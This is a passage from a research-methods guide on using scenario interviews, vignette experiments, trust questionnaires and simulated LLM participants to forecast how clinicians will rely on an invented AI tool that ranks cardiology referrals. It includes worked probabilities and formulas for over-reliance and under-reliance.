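| Fault | Faulty wording | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A leading plot | "Dr Osei trusts the tool without looking, and the patient dies. What should Dr Osei have done?" | Stop before the decision: "Dr Osei has not yet confirmed the priority." |
| A tool that never errs | "The tool finds every urgent letter. Would you rely on it?" | Include errors: "The tool ranks some urgent letters as routine." |
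| An unstated error rate | "The tool is sometimes wrong." | "Of 40 urgent letters in a typical month, the tool ranks about 2 as routine. Three cardiologists agreed on which letters were urgent." |
| A capability that will be out of date by launch | "The tool looks for keywords and cannot understand a whole letter." | "The patient has not yet had a heart scan, so neither the letter nor the tool includes a result." |

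Participants can see the moral of the leading plot, so almost everyone will say that Dr Osei should have checked. If the tool never errs, checking is pointless, and participants who say they would rely on it are only being logical. If the tool is described as "sometimes wrong", one clinician may imagine an error every day and another an error every year. When the team doesn't know the error rate, it can write two branches, for example one where the tool ranks 1 in 20 urgent letters as routine and one where it ranks 1 in 5 as routine.

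The last fault is especially common with AI because models improve quickly. If the hospital takes a year to introduce its tool, a limitation that was real when the team wrote the scenario may be gone. Constraints that hold for any design are safer, as Miller and Feigh suggest. For example, Lesiawan and colleagues point out that some information is missing from referrals because nobody has done the test yet, so no model could supply the result.

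The team should keep a record of these choices. *Development of GROVE* (Hillen, Visser and colleagues, 2025) contains a reporting checklist for vignette experiments in healthcare, most of which also suits interviews. The checklist covers what the researchers varied and held constant, which experts helped, how many pilots they ran, what they changed afterwards, and whether participants found the story realistic.

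### From answers to forecasts

Suppose the team has interviewed twelve clinicians, six senior and six junior. It turns their answers into three forecasts:

| Invented forecast for version 1 | Probability | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| In the first three months, clinicians open the original letter in at least half of disagreements | 0.8 | Software logs |
| In the same period, seniors overrule the tool in a larger share of disagreements than juniors do | 0.6 | Logs and staff grades |
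| Within the first month, someone reports that the tool ranked an urgent letter as routine | 0.3 | The hospital's incident reports |

A disagreement is any case in which the clinician's provisional priority differs from the tool's, and overruling means that the final priority still differs.

The first forecast draws on interviews in which ten of the twelve clinicians said they would open the letter when the tool disagreed, but only five said they would when time was short. The team observed the clinic and saw about a quarter of sessions end in that kind of rush. If disagreements are equally common in all sessions, the clinicians' stated intentions imply a rate of 0.75 × 10/12 + 0.25 × 5/12, or about 73%. People do not always do what they intend, but the rate stays above half if they follow through more than about 69% of the time. The team thinks there is a 20% chance that they won't, so it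 puts the probability of a rate above half at 0.8. The 20% is a judgement and can't be calculated from the interviews.

The evidence for the second forecast is weak. Four of six seniors and three of six juniors said they would keep their own priority, a difference of one person. Seniors may be more confident, but juniors may be more afraid of delaying an urgent patient. The team therefore puts the probability only slightly above 50%.

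The third forecast depends more on arithmetic than on the interviews. The clinic gets about 400 letters a month. About 40 are urgent, and the tool will probably rank about 2 of those as routine. The team guesses that a clinician will notice half of these errors and report a third of those noticed, so each error has a 1 in 6 chance of leading to a report. The chance of at least one report is 1 − (5/6)², or about 0.31. If no report arrives, the tool may have made no errors or nobody may have noticed them, and the hospital would need to audit the letters to find out which.

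The team dates the forecasts and gives them to someone outside the project before the tool goes live. The team doesn't show them to the clinicians, who might open more letters if they knew someone was counting. Such records are also useful when a project fails. Lesiawan and colleagues learned that an earlier attempt to use AI on cardiology referrals at Waitematā had failed, but they could not find out why.

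### Why vivid detail misleads

Here is another prediction about the invented clinic: "In the first month, a senior cardiologist becomes suspicious of a vague reason, opens the letter, finds that the tool has ranked an urgent patient as routine, and reports the error." Many people would find this more convincing than "someone reports a wrong ranking", yet it has to be less likely or at most equally likely. Every month in which the detailed story happens is also a month in which someone reports a wrong ranking, and there are other ways for a report to come about. For any events A and B, the conjunction rule states:

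P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

If the short prediction has a probability of 0.3, the detailed one cannot have a higher probability. The probability that all three of the team's forecasts come true also cannot exceed 0.3, because the least likely of them has a probability of 0.3.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed that professionals can judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both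 events. Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate, apparently because it gave the suspension a cause.

People don't seem to be simply misreading such questions as asking how likely the effect is once the cause has occurred. Tversky and Kahneman tested this possibility by asking students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. Of these students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second percentage, and their average estimate for it was 45%. Other students estimated what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, and their average was 59%. If the first students had simply misread the question, the two averages would have been similar.

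In the same experiment, two changes to the question made the error less common. The share of students making it fell from 65% to 31% when they first estimated the percentage of men over 55 as well. It was 25% when students were asked "how many of the 100 participants" instead of for percentages, and 11% with both changes. A team can make both changes in its own forecasts by asking in how many of the next 100 disagreements the clinician will open the letter, in how many the clinician will overrule the tool, and in how many both will happen.

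Scenarios can still be concrete if the team separates the details that participants take as given from those whose likelihood someone has to judge. "Forty letters remain" is given, and it helps participants say what they would do in that case. It would be a mistake to then treat their answer as a forecast for every afternoon without asking how often 40 letters remain. For this reason, the first forecast counted rushed sessions as a quarter of the total.

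Stories also make success look too likely. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios make an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seem more likely than an equally likely outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a plan failing. A story in which the ranking tool works is easy to write, but the tool might fail because of a new letter template, a network fault or something nobody has thought of. Tversky and Kahneman still consider scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and for showing that an outcome is feasible.

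### Studying several futures

What-if branches change details within one future, but that future may itself be the wrong one. In *Triangulating on Possible Futures*, Salovaara and Vahvelainen (2025) therefore suggest studying at least two. They asked 13 people to imagine being freelancers who judge whether business news is good or bad for a company's share price. Each participant spent an imaginary morning at one company and an afternoon at another, using a different prototype at each. At one company, participants could form their own opinion before asking for the AI's judgment, and the feedback stressed their professional growth. At the other, the AI always showed its judgment first and was trained on their corrections so that it could eventually replace them. The AI was fake in both cases, and its advice was deliberately wrong on three of every 18 articles.

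Some findings appeared in both futures. Twelve of the 13 participants saw working with the AI as an opportunity and not a threat, and on average they agreed with more than half of the wrong advice. Other findings differed between the futures. Nine participants felt highly in control at the first company, but only four did at the second. Participants treated performance feedback as a chance to learn at the first company and as a game at the second. Salovaara and Vahvelainen point out that if they had studied only the first company, they might have reported learning as their main result and expected it to apply widely.

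Salovaara and Vahvelainen regard findings that appeared in both futures as more broadly plausible. This is reasonable, but it is easy to give the overlap too much weight, because the two futures also shared a task, a fake AI and a group of participants. The participants all came from business-related interest groups at one university, so their optimism about AI may be particular to them. Salovaara and Vahvelainen also warn that an overlap may sometimes reveal only irrelevant similarities.

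In the second future for the referral tool, the hospital could use clinicians' corrections to prepare the tool to decline letters by itself. If clinicians say they would open the letters in both futures, the first forecast depends less on the hospital's plans. If they say they would stop correcting a tool that is going to replace them, the team has learned something it would have missed by using four branches within one future.

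Salovaara and Vahvelainen argue that two versions of one prototype cost much less than two separate prototypes, and adding a second future to a written scenario takes little extra work. Interview time is a bigger problem, because a base scenario and four branches at six minutes each take half an hour, and a second future doubles that. The team could show each future to half of the clinicians, but then it would have only six people for each and could not compare one person's answers across both. Researchers must also know enough to choose a contrast that matters, since two futures that differ only in screen colour would get nearly the same answers.

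### How provocative should it be?

If a scenario is too mild, participants describe their present habits and approve of the tool. In *Playing with Provocations*, Vines (2018) recounts workshops on future banking with people in their eighties. Ideas such as video banking and top-up debit cards resembled services people already knew, and the groups agreed with them and had little to discuss. An exploding handbag to deter thieves was at the other extreme. Vines reports that jokes like this sometimes fell flat or distracted people from the ideas behind them.

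The ideas that worked best changed the social arrangements around something familiar. In a project on care for older people, the technology was mostly dull things like timetables and reward cards, but the suggestion that volunteers might be rewarded for caring led to debates about what care is. Vines uses the designers Dunne and Raby's term "slight strangeness" for this middle ground between the familiar and the strange, and admits that his team found it partly by accident. He did not compare mild and strange versions of the same idea, so his account is based more on experience than on measurement.

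Participants often agree with researchers out of politeness, but Vines found that an obviously flawed idea made it easy for them to start criticising. Absurd scenarios can therefore help a team discover what people value. They are much less useful for forecasting what people will do, because participants will never face the choices described, such as whether to carry an exploding handbag. For forecasts, the base scenario should be ordinary, and any strange branch should come last so that it can't influence the other answers.

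For the referral tool, such a branch might be "The hospital now publishes how often each doctor overrules the tool." If a clinician angrily says they would stop overruling it, the interviewer can remove the publication but keep the counting by saying "Only you can see your own figure." If the clinician would still overrule the tool less often, being counted may be enough to change what they do. If their answer returns to what it was before the branch, they were reacting to the publicity, and the team should leave the angry answer out of its forecasts unless the hospital really plans to publish the figures.

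## Who should take part, and can language models stand in for them?

The team in the invented referral example interviewed twelve clinicians. Its main forecast was about whether clinicians would open letters, so it made sense to interview them. But for that forecast the team also assumed that a quarter of sessions would be rushed. That share depends on how many sessions the head of the clinic schedules, which the team could not have learned by interviewing more clinicians.

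### Whom to recruit

Four groups can answer questions about the referral tool that the others can only guess at:

| Group | In the invented example | What to ask them |
|---|---|---|
| Future users | Cardiologists who sort the letters | What would you look at before confirming a priority? |
| People subject to the decisions | Patients, and the GPs who refer them | What would you do if the clinic marked the letter "routine"? |
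| Managers | The head of the clinic | How many letters will each session have once the tool is in use? |
| People who maintain the tool | Hospital IT staff and the supplier | Who would notice if a new letter template upset the rankings? |

Answers from one group can change a forecast about another. Suppose GPs say they would learn which words move a letter up the ranking and use those words more often. The tool would then rank more letters too high, and cardiologists would disagree with it more often than you would expect from last year's letters.

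Teams often let one group answer for another because the first is easier to reach. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 papers on AI projects that involved stakeholders and interviewed 12 of the researchers behind them. In one project, educators played the part of children to help design a robot. In another, actors trained to play patients helped a team explore what caregivers might need. One researcher admitted that their team started with the people it could easily contact and left out the groups it wanted to benefit.

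A stand-in knows the other group's situation only from the outside. A cardiologist can say that patients complain about long waits, but may not know which patients give up and which go to the emergency department. A manager asked whether clinicians will open the letter may describe the official procedure. Such answers are still useful, but the team should record them as one group's guess about another and give them less weight. Delgado and colleagues add that even a real member of a group can't speak for everyone in it.

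Convenience also affects who takes part within a group. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. At the referral clinic, the first volunteers will probably be the doctors who find AI interesting, so drawing names from the staff rota would be better.

The team also has to decide whether to question people alone or together. Barnett and colleagues note in their scenario review that interview participants learn little from each other, while workshops take a lot of time and some people engage much more than others. A junior doctor is also unlikely to admit to skipping letters while the head of the clinic is listening. But the controllers in Dekker and Woods's study abandoned their first answers only because colleagues objected. The team can get some of the benefits of both by interviewing people alone first and then bringing together colleagues of the same rank.

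### How much say participants have

Delgado and colleagues distinguish four levels of participation. The examples here are again invented:

- **Consult:** people state their preferences. Clinicians say which of the tool's reasons they find useful.
- **Include:** people discuss options that someone else has defined. Clinicians and patients debate two versions of the screen.
- **Collaborate:** people help create the options. GPs and cardiologists design a new referral form together.
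- **Own:** people shape the process and decide the outcome. A committee of patients and staff decides whether the clinic should have a ranking tool at all.

Scenarios can be used at any of these levels, but an interview about a finished scenario is consultation. Most of the 80 projects were also consultation. All of them let participants influence the user interface, but only eight involved participants in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and none let them rule out AI. The last figure may partly reflect how the sample was chosen, because Delgado and colleagues only included papers that described the design of an AI system. If participants had talked a team out of using AI, the project would probably have been left out.

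Critics object that consultation can lend legitimacy to a decision already made. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) warns against "participation-washing", and *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) argues that companies benefit from expanding the use of AI behind a facade of participation. For example, a hospital could sign the contract in March, interview twelve clinicians in April, and then announce that it had consulted its staff. Delgado and colleagues interviewed some researchers who defended limited participation as better than none, but argue that it can be worse, for instance when it replaces something more meaningful.

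Clinicians may correctly predict that they will open the letters even if nobody asked them whether they wanted the tool, but being left out of that decision gives them a reason to distort their answers. Someone who hopes to stop the purchase may exaggerate the problems, and someone who thinks it is settled may not bother to mention them. The team should therefore tell participants at the start which decisions are still open. If the purchase is not one of them, the hospital should call the study a forecast, not a consultation.

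### What "no prior use" means in 2026

First-time participants have not used the system under study, but in 2026 they will often have used another AI. OpenAI alone has 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one in seven people on Earth, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Recruiting only clinicians who have never used a chatbot would be a mistake, because they would be unlike the staff who will use the tool.

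Participants who have used chatbots may expect too much or too little of the system in the scenario, and so describe how they would treat a chatbot instead. One cardiologist may expect to ask the referral tool follow-up questions, which it can't answer. Another may have caught a chatbot inventing a reference and expect the tool to invent symptoms.

The team can record this experience with a few factual questions:

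- Which AI tools have you used in the past month, and how often?
- Did you use any of them for clinical work?
- When did one last give you a wrong answer, and how did you find out?
- Have you ever used a tool that ranks or scores patients?

It is best to ask these questions in a form several days before the interview. Asking them just before the scenario will make participants think of chatbots, and if they are asked afterwards, the scenario may influence the answers. The form needs a date, because someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 has a different idea of AI from someone who used one this morning.

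With so few people, the team has to rely more on participants' reasons than on percentages. Suppose eight of the twelve clinicians use a chatbot every week. Seven of those eight say they would open the letter when the tool disagrees, and so do three of the other four. That is 88% against 75%, but one more yes in the smaller group would have reversed the order. The weekly users may also be mostly juniors, and then the team can't separate the effect of chatbot experience from that of rank. The team can learn more from a what-if branch that adds, "The tool is not a chatbot and cannot answer questions." If a clinician's answer changes, the original answer depended on an expectation that the real tool would not have met.

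### Language models as scenario writers

A language model can draft many scenarios in the time a researcher needs for one. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) used GPT-4 to write short stories about harms from AI in the news media, set in the United States in 2029. The model then rewrote each story as if the transparency rule in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act were in force. A total of 234 people rated the stories, with six rating each pair. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average severity was 3.66 for the original stories and 0.38 lower for the rewritten ones.

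The study also shows what such a model can leave out. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only a broad theme such as well-being, it wrote about mental harm nine times out of ten and never about physical harm. They got more variety by naming 50 specific harms, from a list based on scenarios that people had written. GPT-4 still produced usable stories for only 39 of the 50, and discrimination was among the failures. A team that asks a model for "some risks of a referral tool" may likewise get the same risk several times.

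The ratings are weak evidence about the rule itself, because GPT-4 invented both the harm and the rule's effect on it. In one original story, a reader called Mary is trapped in one-sided political news. In the rewritten version, she sees a label saying that an article is AI-generated, grows suspicious and looks for opposing views written by humans. Raters reasonably found this version two points less severe, but GPT-4 wrote the story so that the label worked as the rule's supporters would hope. Whether real readers would respond as Mary does is an open question. To avoid this problem, the base scenario about Dr Osei stops before the decision, and a team should check that a model's drafts stop there too.

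Generated stories look more useful for helping people think of a wider range of possibilities. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 45 people described good and bad uses of an imagined health tool, such as one that infers stress from a video of someone's face. One group of 15 started without a story. A second group first read two generated stories, one in which the tool helped and one in which it did harm. The third discussed such stories with simulated experts.

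| Group | Types of harm named, out of 17 | Share of answers in the three commonest types | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No story | 7 | 79% | 2.33 |
| Stories | 10 | 61% | 2.93 |
| Stories and discussion | 17 | 43% | 3.70 |

Entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that name harm type i. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the number of equally common types that would be just as diverse, which is about 5 for the first group, 8 for the second and 13 for the third.

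The differences are large, but the stories may not be the only cause. Both story groups also saw five extra slides about using stories to think about harms and benefits, and the third group spent longer on the study. Most participants had technical backgrounds, and the two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately. Zhao and colleagues also had no way to check which harms would occur, so a longer list of harms is not necessarily more accurate. Stories like these are most useful to a forecasting team while it is still choosing what to ask about.

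### Language models as participants

Some researchers also have the model answer the questions. They describe a person to it, give it the same text that human participants would read, and record its reply.

The best results come from survey experiments. As *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports, Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate preregistered experiments on a representative panel of Americans, and the predicted effects correlated with the real ones at r = 0.85. The correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies, which the model could not have seen in training, and GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters. But a correlation doesn't show whether the predicted effects are the right size. If every predicted effect were twice the real one, r would still be 1. GPT-4 also did poorly on field experiments and on differences between demographic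 groups.

Field experiments are more relevant to a hospital because they measure what people do. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy. The experiments came from well-known economics papers, so the models' training data may have included some of the results. Predictions were less accurate for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. They may also be less accurate for the referral clinic, where a doctor's decision to check may depend on whether colleagues check.

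In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o repeat three foreign-policy experiments. One of them tested whether people take more risks in an epidemic when the options are framed as lives lost instead of lives saved. For individuals, the model's results matched the human results in all three experiments. For groups that discussed the problem first, the simulated effect went in the same direction as the human one in five of six comparisons, although its size could be wrong. Zhu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose which experiments to run on people. The original experiments date from 2022, so GPT-4o's training data may have included them.

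Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used a much larger experiment, in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. Three small or older language models answered as each of these people. On a 100-point scale, the models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, almost as accurate as simple regressions fitted to human data, which were off by 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with only about 4 for the regressions. Realistic answers therefore did not guarantee accurate effects. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers, as a team without experimental results would have to, made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine cases.

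More important for forecasting behaviour, they found that GPT-4o-mini overstated the link between believing in climate change and taking action. The correlation was only 0.11 among the human participants, but it was 0.39 in the model's answers and 0.75 when a prompt told the model to reason from values and beliefs. A simulated cardiologist who believes in careful checking may therefore check far more reliably than a real one. The overstated link can't fully explain the models' errors, because the prompt that produced the 0.75 correlation also gave the best estimates of the messages' effects. Newer models may do better, but a team would need human results to find out.

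Qualitative researchers have other objections. For *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (Kapania, Agnew and colleagues, 2024), 19 of them tried interviewing a language model. Its stories sounded surprisingly familiar to them at first, but in longer conversations they found the answers lacked depth and context. They also objected that a simulation takes away people's chance to consent and to speak for themselves.

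*Feeding the Brain and Selling the Soul* (St. Gray, Kochever and Zarei, 2026) describes a similar experience at a car company, where researchers used models as "mock customers" for future in-car entertainment. One model listed 30 trips that a teacher called Bea might take. The models also suggested a journey the team had overlooked, taking home a newly adopted dog, although some of the researchers had done this themselves. But when the team asked for something new, the models repeated an earlier journey about half the time. Bea's commute didn't vary with the traffic or her mood unless someone asked for it. St. Gray and colleagues advise against replacing participants with models.

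None of these tests compared simulated participants' responses with how people later used a new system. Zhao and colleagues came closest when they repeated their study of imagined health tools with 150 simulated participants. The three groups ranked in the same order, but their entropies were only 1.84, 2.21 and 3.16, so the simulated participants named a narrower range of harms than the 45 real ones. Nobody had used the tools, so the study compared a model's guesses with people's guesses.

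The referral team could run the missing test with little extra work. Before launch, it would have a model answer as each of the twelve clinicians, use the answers to forecast how often clinicians will open the letter, and store this forecast with the one from the real interviews. After three months, the team would check the software logs to see which forecast was closer. A result from one clinic would settle very little, but results from fifty might settle the question. Until someone has done this, a team can use simulated participants to find confusing sentences and missing branches before the pilot, but should exclude them when counting how many clinicians said they would check.

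## How are trust and scrutiny elicited and measured?

Suppose one of the twelve clinicians in the referral example says, "I'd trust the tool, I'd usually open the letter anyway, and when I'm busy I'd go with whatever it suggests." This answer describes an attitude (trusting the tool), a check (opening the letter) and a behaviour (following the suggestion when busy). If the interviewer had asked only "Would you trust it?", the clinician would have said yes, and the hospital would not have learned whether they would open the letter.

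Researchers often confuse trust, which is an attitude, with reliance, which is a behaviour. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) compare two experiments that were both meant to measure trust in an algorithm. Lai and Tan counted how often people followed a machine's judgement of whether a hotel review was genuine, and reported that some explanations increased trust. Cheng and colleagues gave people a questionnaire about an algorithm for university admissions, and found that explanations made no difference to trust. The results seem to conflict because the first experiment measured reliance and the second measured trust. Scharowski and colleagues warn against inferring reliance from a questionnaire alone, or trust from behaviour alone.

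The same result can be reported as trust in one paper and reliance in another. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, reports a correlation of 0.425 between "subjective trust" and following the AI's advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlation but calls the questionnaire scores "subjective reliance". A reader of only the second paper could easily think that both variables were measures of behaviour.

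### Interview probes

These invented probes follow the branch in which Dr Osei has picked "soon" and the tool ranks the letter as routine:

| Topic | Probes |
|---|---|
| Reliance | "What priority would you enter now?" "If you couldn't find out anything more, whose priority would you use?" |
| Scrutiny | "What, if anything, would you look at next?" "What would you be looking for?" "What would make you stop checking?" |
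| Trust | "How likely is the tool to be right about this patient?" "What would make you expect more of it, or less?" |

It is best to ask for the decision before any criticism of the tool, because a clinician who has just criticised it may feel obliged to reject its ranking. The interviewer can then repeat "What would you look at next?" until the clinician says "Nothing, I'd decide." The answers list the clinician's checks in order, and a clinician who is short of time will probably skip the later ones first.

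The interview question "What would make you stop checking?" can be understood in two useful ways. A clinician may say what would let them stop checking a particular letter, such as finding a normal heart scan, or what would lead them to stop checking letters altogether, such as seeing a hundred sensible rankings. The interviewer should then ask about the meaning the clinician did not choose.

People who have used a system can answer questions about trust from memory. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, interviewers asked clinicians when they had started to trust the tool, felt sceptical of it, or judged a case differently from its prediction. First-time participants have no such experiences to recall, so the interviewer has to describe a hypothetical one, such as "You have now agreed with the tool on thirty letters in a row. Would you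 do anything differently?"

### Coding the answers

To compare interviews, researchers code them, which means attaching short labels to passages. A forecasting team needs codes for conditions for trust (what has to be true before someone expects the tool to help) and for kinds of check. Here are some invented examples:

| Statement | Code |
|---|---|
| "I'd believe it if our own consultants had tested it here" | Condition for trust: local testing |
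| "It's probably fine for chest pain, less so for odd cases" | Condition for trust: familiar type of case |
| "I'd open the letter and read the medication list" | Check: original source |
| "I'd ask whoever is in the next room" | Check: colleague |
| "I'd see whether the reason sounds sensible" | Check: plausibility |

The plausibility check needs its own code because the clinician looks only at the tool's output. If the tool has missed a line in the letter, the reason it gives will probably leave out the same line and still sound sensible. A team that codes every kind of check as "would check" will overestimate how many errors clinicians will catch. The team should also code what triggers each check and what ends it, since "opens the letter" and "opens the letter unless rushed" lead to different forecasts.

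Coders have to interpret everyday language. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026), which used scenario interviews with doctors and teachers, gives the example of a doctor who wants to know whether an AI considered drug contraindications (reasons not to give a drug) but doesn't know technical terms such as "variables". Keeping the participant's words beside each code lets others check the interpretation.

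A second coder can show whether the codes are clear enough for someone else to use. Schaffernak (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, analysed 2,607 open-ended answers about doctors who use AI. In the first of two experiments, ChatGPT suggested possible themes, a human coder revised them and coded every answer, and another person independently coded 15% of the answers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.71:

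κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each coder applies a label to half of the answers, pₑ is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.71 means they agree on about 86% of answers. With only twelve interviews, two people can code every answer.

### Trust questionnaires

Most researchers measure trust with a questionnaire. The one that AI researchers use most, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, has twelve statements such as "I am confident in the system", which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust and five express distrust. Its creators saw trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so researchers often reverse the distrust ratings and average all twelve.

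Validating a questionnaire means testing whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, did this with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of an automated car. In one of the two videos the AI worked well, and in the other it failed. The failing chatbot claimed, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5000 and that the sky is brown. These were the average ratings:

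| Video | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives correct answers | 4.57 | 2.31 |
| Chatbot gives absurd answers | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| Car drives safely | 4.10 | 2.90 |
| Car seems not to slow for a pedestrian | 2.06 | 4.95 |

The questionnaire clearly separates good systems from bad ones in the videos, but this was an easy test. A clinician told that a tool misranks 1 in 20 urgent letters has a much subtler judgement to make, and the video results don't show whether the questionnaire would detect it.

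Scharowski and colleagues also tested whether the twelve statements form one scale or two. They used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well an assumed structure reproduces the correlations between people's answers. A single scale fitted badly. Separate scales for trust and distrust fitted much better, but one measure of misfit was still 0.103, above the researchers' target of less than 0.06. They also acknowledge that people may respond differently to negatively worded statements, which could make one scale look like two. Still, trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, much weaker than the −0.95 that led Jian and colleagues to combine them. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the trust and distrust statements separately.

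This matters especially for first-time participants. One clinician might average 2 on trust and 2 on distrust because they know nothing about the tool. Another might average 5 on trust and 6.2 on distrust because they expect it to be good at common problems and dangerous with rare ones. Combining the ratings gives both a score of 3.67, even though the first needs information and the second already has a plan for when to check the tool's output.

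A single trust score can also hide opposing judgements that offset each other. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), people rated the message and safety of financial advice more favourably when it was written in the style of an online community than in the style of an AI, but they thought the community-style source knew less. Overall trust did not differ significantly between the two styles. With twelve participants, a questionnaire is therefore most useful for prompting follow-up questions, such as "You gave high ratings for both trust and distrust. Which letters were you thinking of?"

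### Vignette experiments

What-if branches show how a few people reason about a change, while a vignette experiment can estimate the average effect of several changes at once, because researchers vary them at random across hundreds of people. For example, the 2019 study *In AI We Trust?* combined seven features, each with two versions, into 128 descriptions. The researchers kept the 320 of 362 online workers who answered enough attention questions correctly. Each worker rated one process for planning a customer's meals and one for setting a prison sentence, with the other six features chosen at random.

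That produced 640 ratings, or only five per description. But to estimate the effect of one feature, the researchers could compare all 320 ratings of descriptions with one version to all 320 with the other. The average ratings of trustworthiness, on a scale from 1 to 4, were:

| Feature | Higher-rated version | Lower-rated version |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Meal plan: 2.4 | Prison sentence: 2.0 |
| Facts about training and testing | Available: 2.4 | Unavailable: 2.0 |
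| How the model reaches its result | People can examine it: 2.4 | Black box: 2.1 |
| Who trained the model | Data scientists: 2.3 | Automated process: 2.1 |
| Results for other people | Available: 2.3 | Unavailable: 2.2 |
| The model's confidence | Available: 2.3 | Unavailable: 2.2 |
| Who makes the decision | Human: 2.3 | AI: 2.2 |

The last two differences were not statistically significant. However, information about the model's confidence raised ratings by 0.2 to 0.3 points when the AI made the decision alone and had little effect when a human decided, a difference that a study varying only one feature would have missed.

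The numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because few people in 2019 had ever talked to a capable chatbot. The wording also raises doubts that apply to newer studies. Descriptions without facts about training stated that no information would be made available, and one participant responded, "It makes me think they are hiding something." Part of the effect may therefore be a reaction to secrecy. A prison sentence also differs from a meal plan in more than its stakes. Several participants objected that an AI deciding sentences has no empathy or morality, but nobody raised this about meal plans.

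The experiment measured only attitudes, but Schaffernak also asked about intended behaviour in two experiments with 489 and 570 people in Germany. Participants imagined being the patient in four eye consultations. The doctor used no AI, an AI that highlighted features in images of the eye, or an AI that also suggested a diagnosis, depending on the participant's group. In the first experiment, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. Willingness to follow the doctor's advice averaged 5.62 and 5.42 respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant.

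The second experiment also varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output. Trust in decisions made with a diagnostic AI was 4.87 if the doctor viewed its suggestion alongside the images, and 5.35 if the doctor formed an opinion first. Dr Osei also forms an opinion first, by picking a provisional priority. This result suggests patients might find that reassuring.

Willingness to follow the advice sometimes changed along with trust. When the doctor viewed everything together in the second experiment, a diagnostic AI lowered trust by 0.64 points and willingness by 0.51 compared with an AI that highlighted features. Schaffernak points out that every story ended with a worrying result that required treatment, so most people would want to follow the advice whatever they thought of the AI. Willingness was measured with a single question about an imagined situation, so the answers show intention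 rather than reliance.

The experiments also show that readers easily miss details. In the first experiment, 15% of respondents could not correctly say afterwards how the doctor had used AI, and Schaffernak excluded them. Most results were similar when they were included, but the effect on whether patients felt treated as individuals was no longer significant. An interviewer can avoid this problem by asking participants to retell the scenario before answering.

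### Calculating over-reliance and under-reliance

To measure reliance, researchers need to know which recommendations were right. The simplest formulas are:

Over-reliance = wrong recommendations accepted / all wrong recommendations

Under-reliance = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations

Suppose a tool gives a clinician 100 recommendations on whether patients are urgent, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The clinician accepts 72 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones, so under-reliance is 8/80, or 10%, and over-reliance is 12/20, or 60%. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right one, and the clinician gets 72 + 8 = 80 cases right. Someone who accepts every recommendation also gets 80 right, so accuracy alone can't be used to tell which of them is checking.

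Researchers don't agree on the formulas, however. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing views of appropriate reliance. One of the main differences is whether researchers take into account what the person thought before seeing the advice. Suppose the same clinician gave a first answer in every case:

| | Tool right (80 cases) | Tool wrong (20 cases) |
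|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 60 cases: keeps all 60 | 10 cases: keeps 8, switches in 2 |
| First answer wrong | 20 cases: switches in 12, keeps 8 | 10 cases: keeps all 10 |

The clinician accepted twelve wrong recommendations but had already made the same mistake in ten of those cases, so the tool misled them only twice. Raees and Papangelis list a formula for over-reliance that counts only right answers changed to wrong ones and divides by all cases in which the person and the tool first disagreed. That gives 2/30, or about 7%, instead of 60%. Their formula for under-reliance gives 8/30, or about 27%, instead of 10%. A hospital could therefore conclude from one report that the clinician accepts the tool's advice too readily, and from another that the same clinician rejects it too readily.

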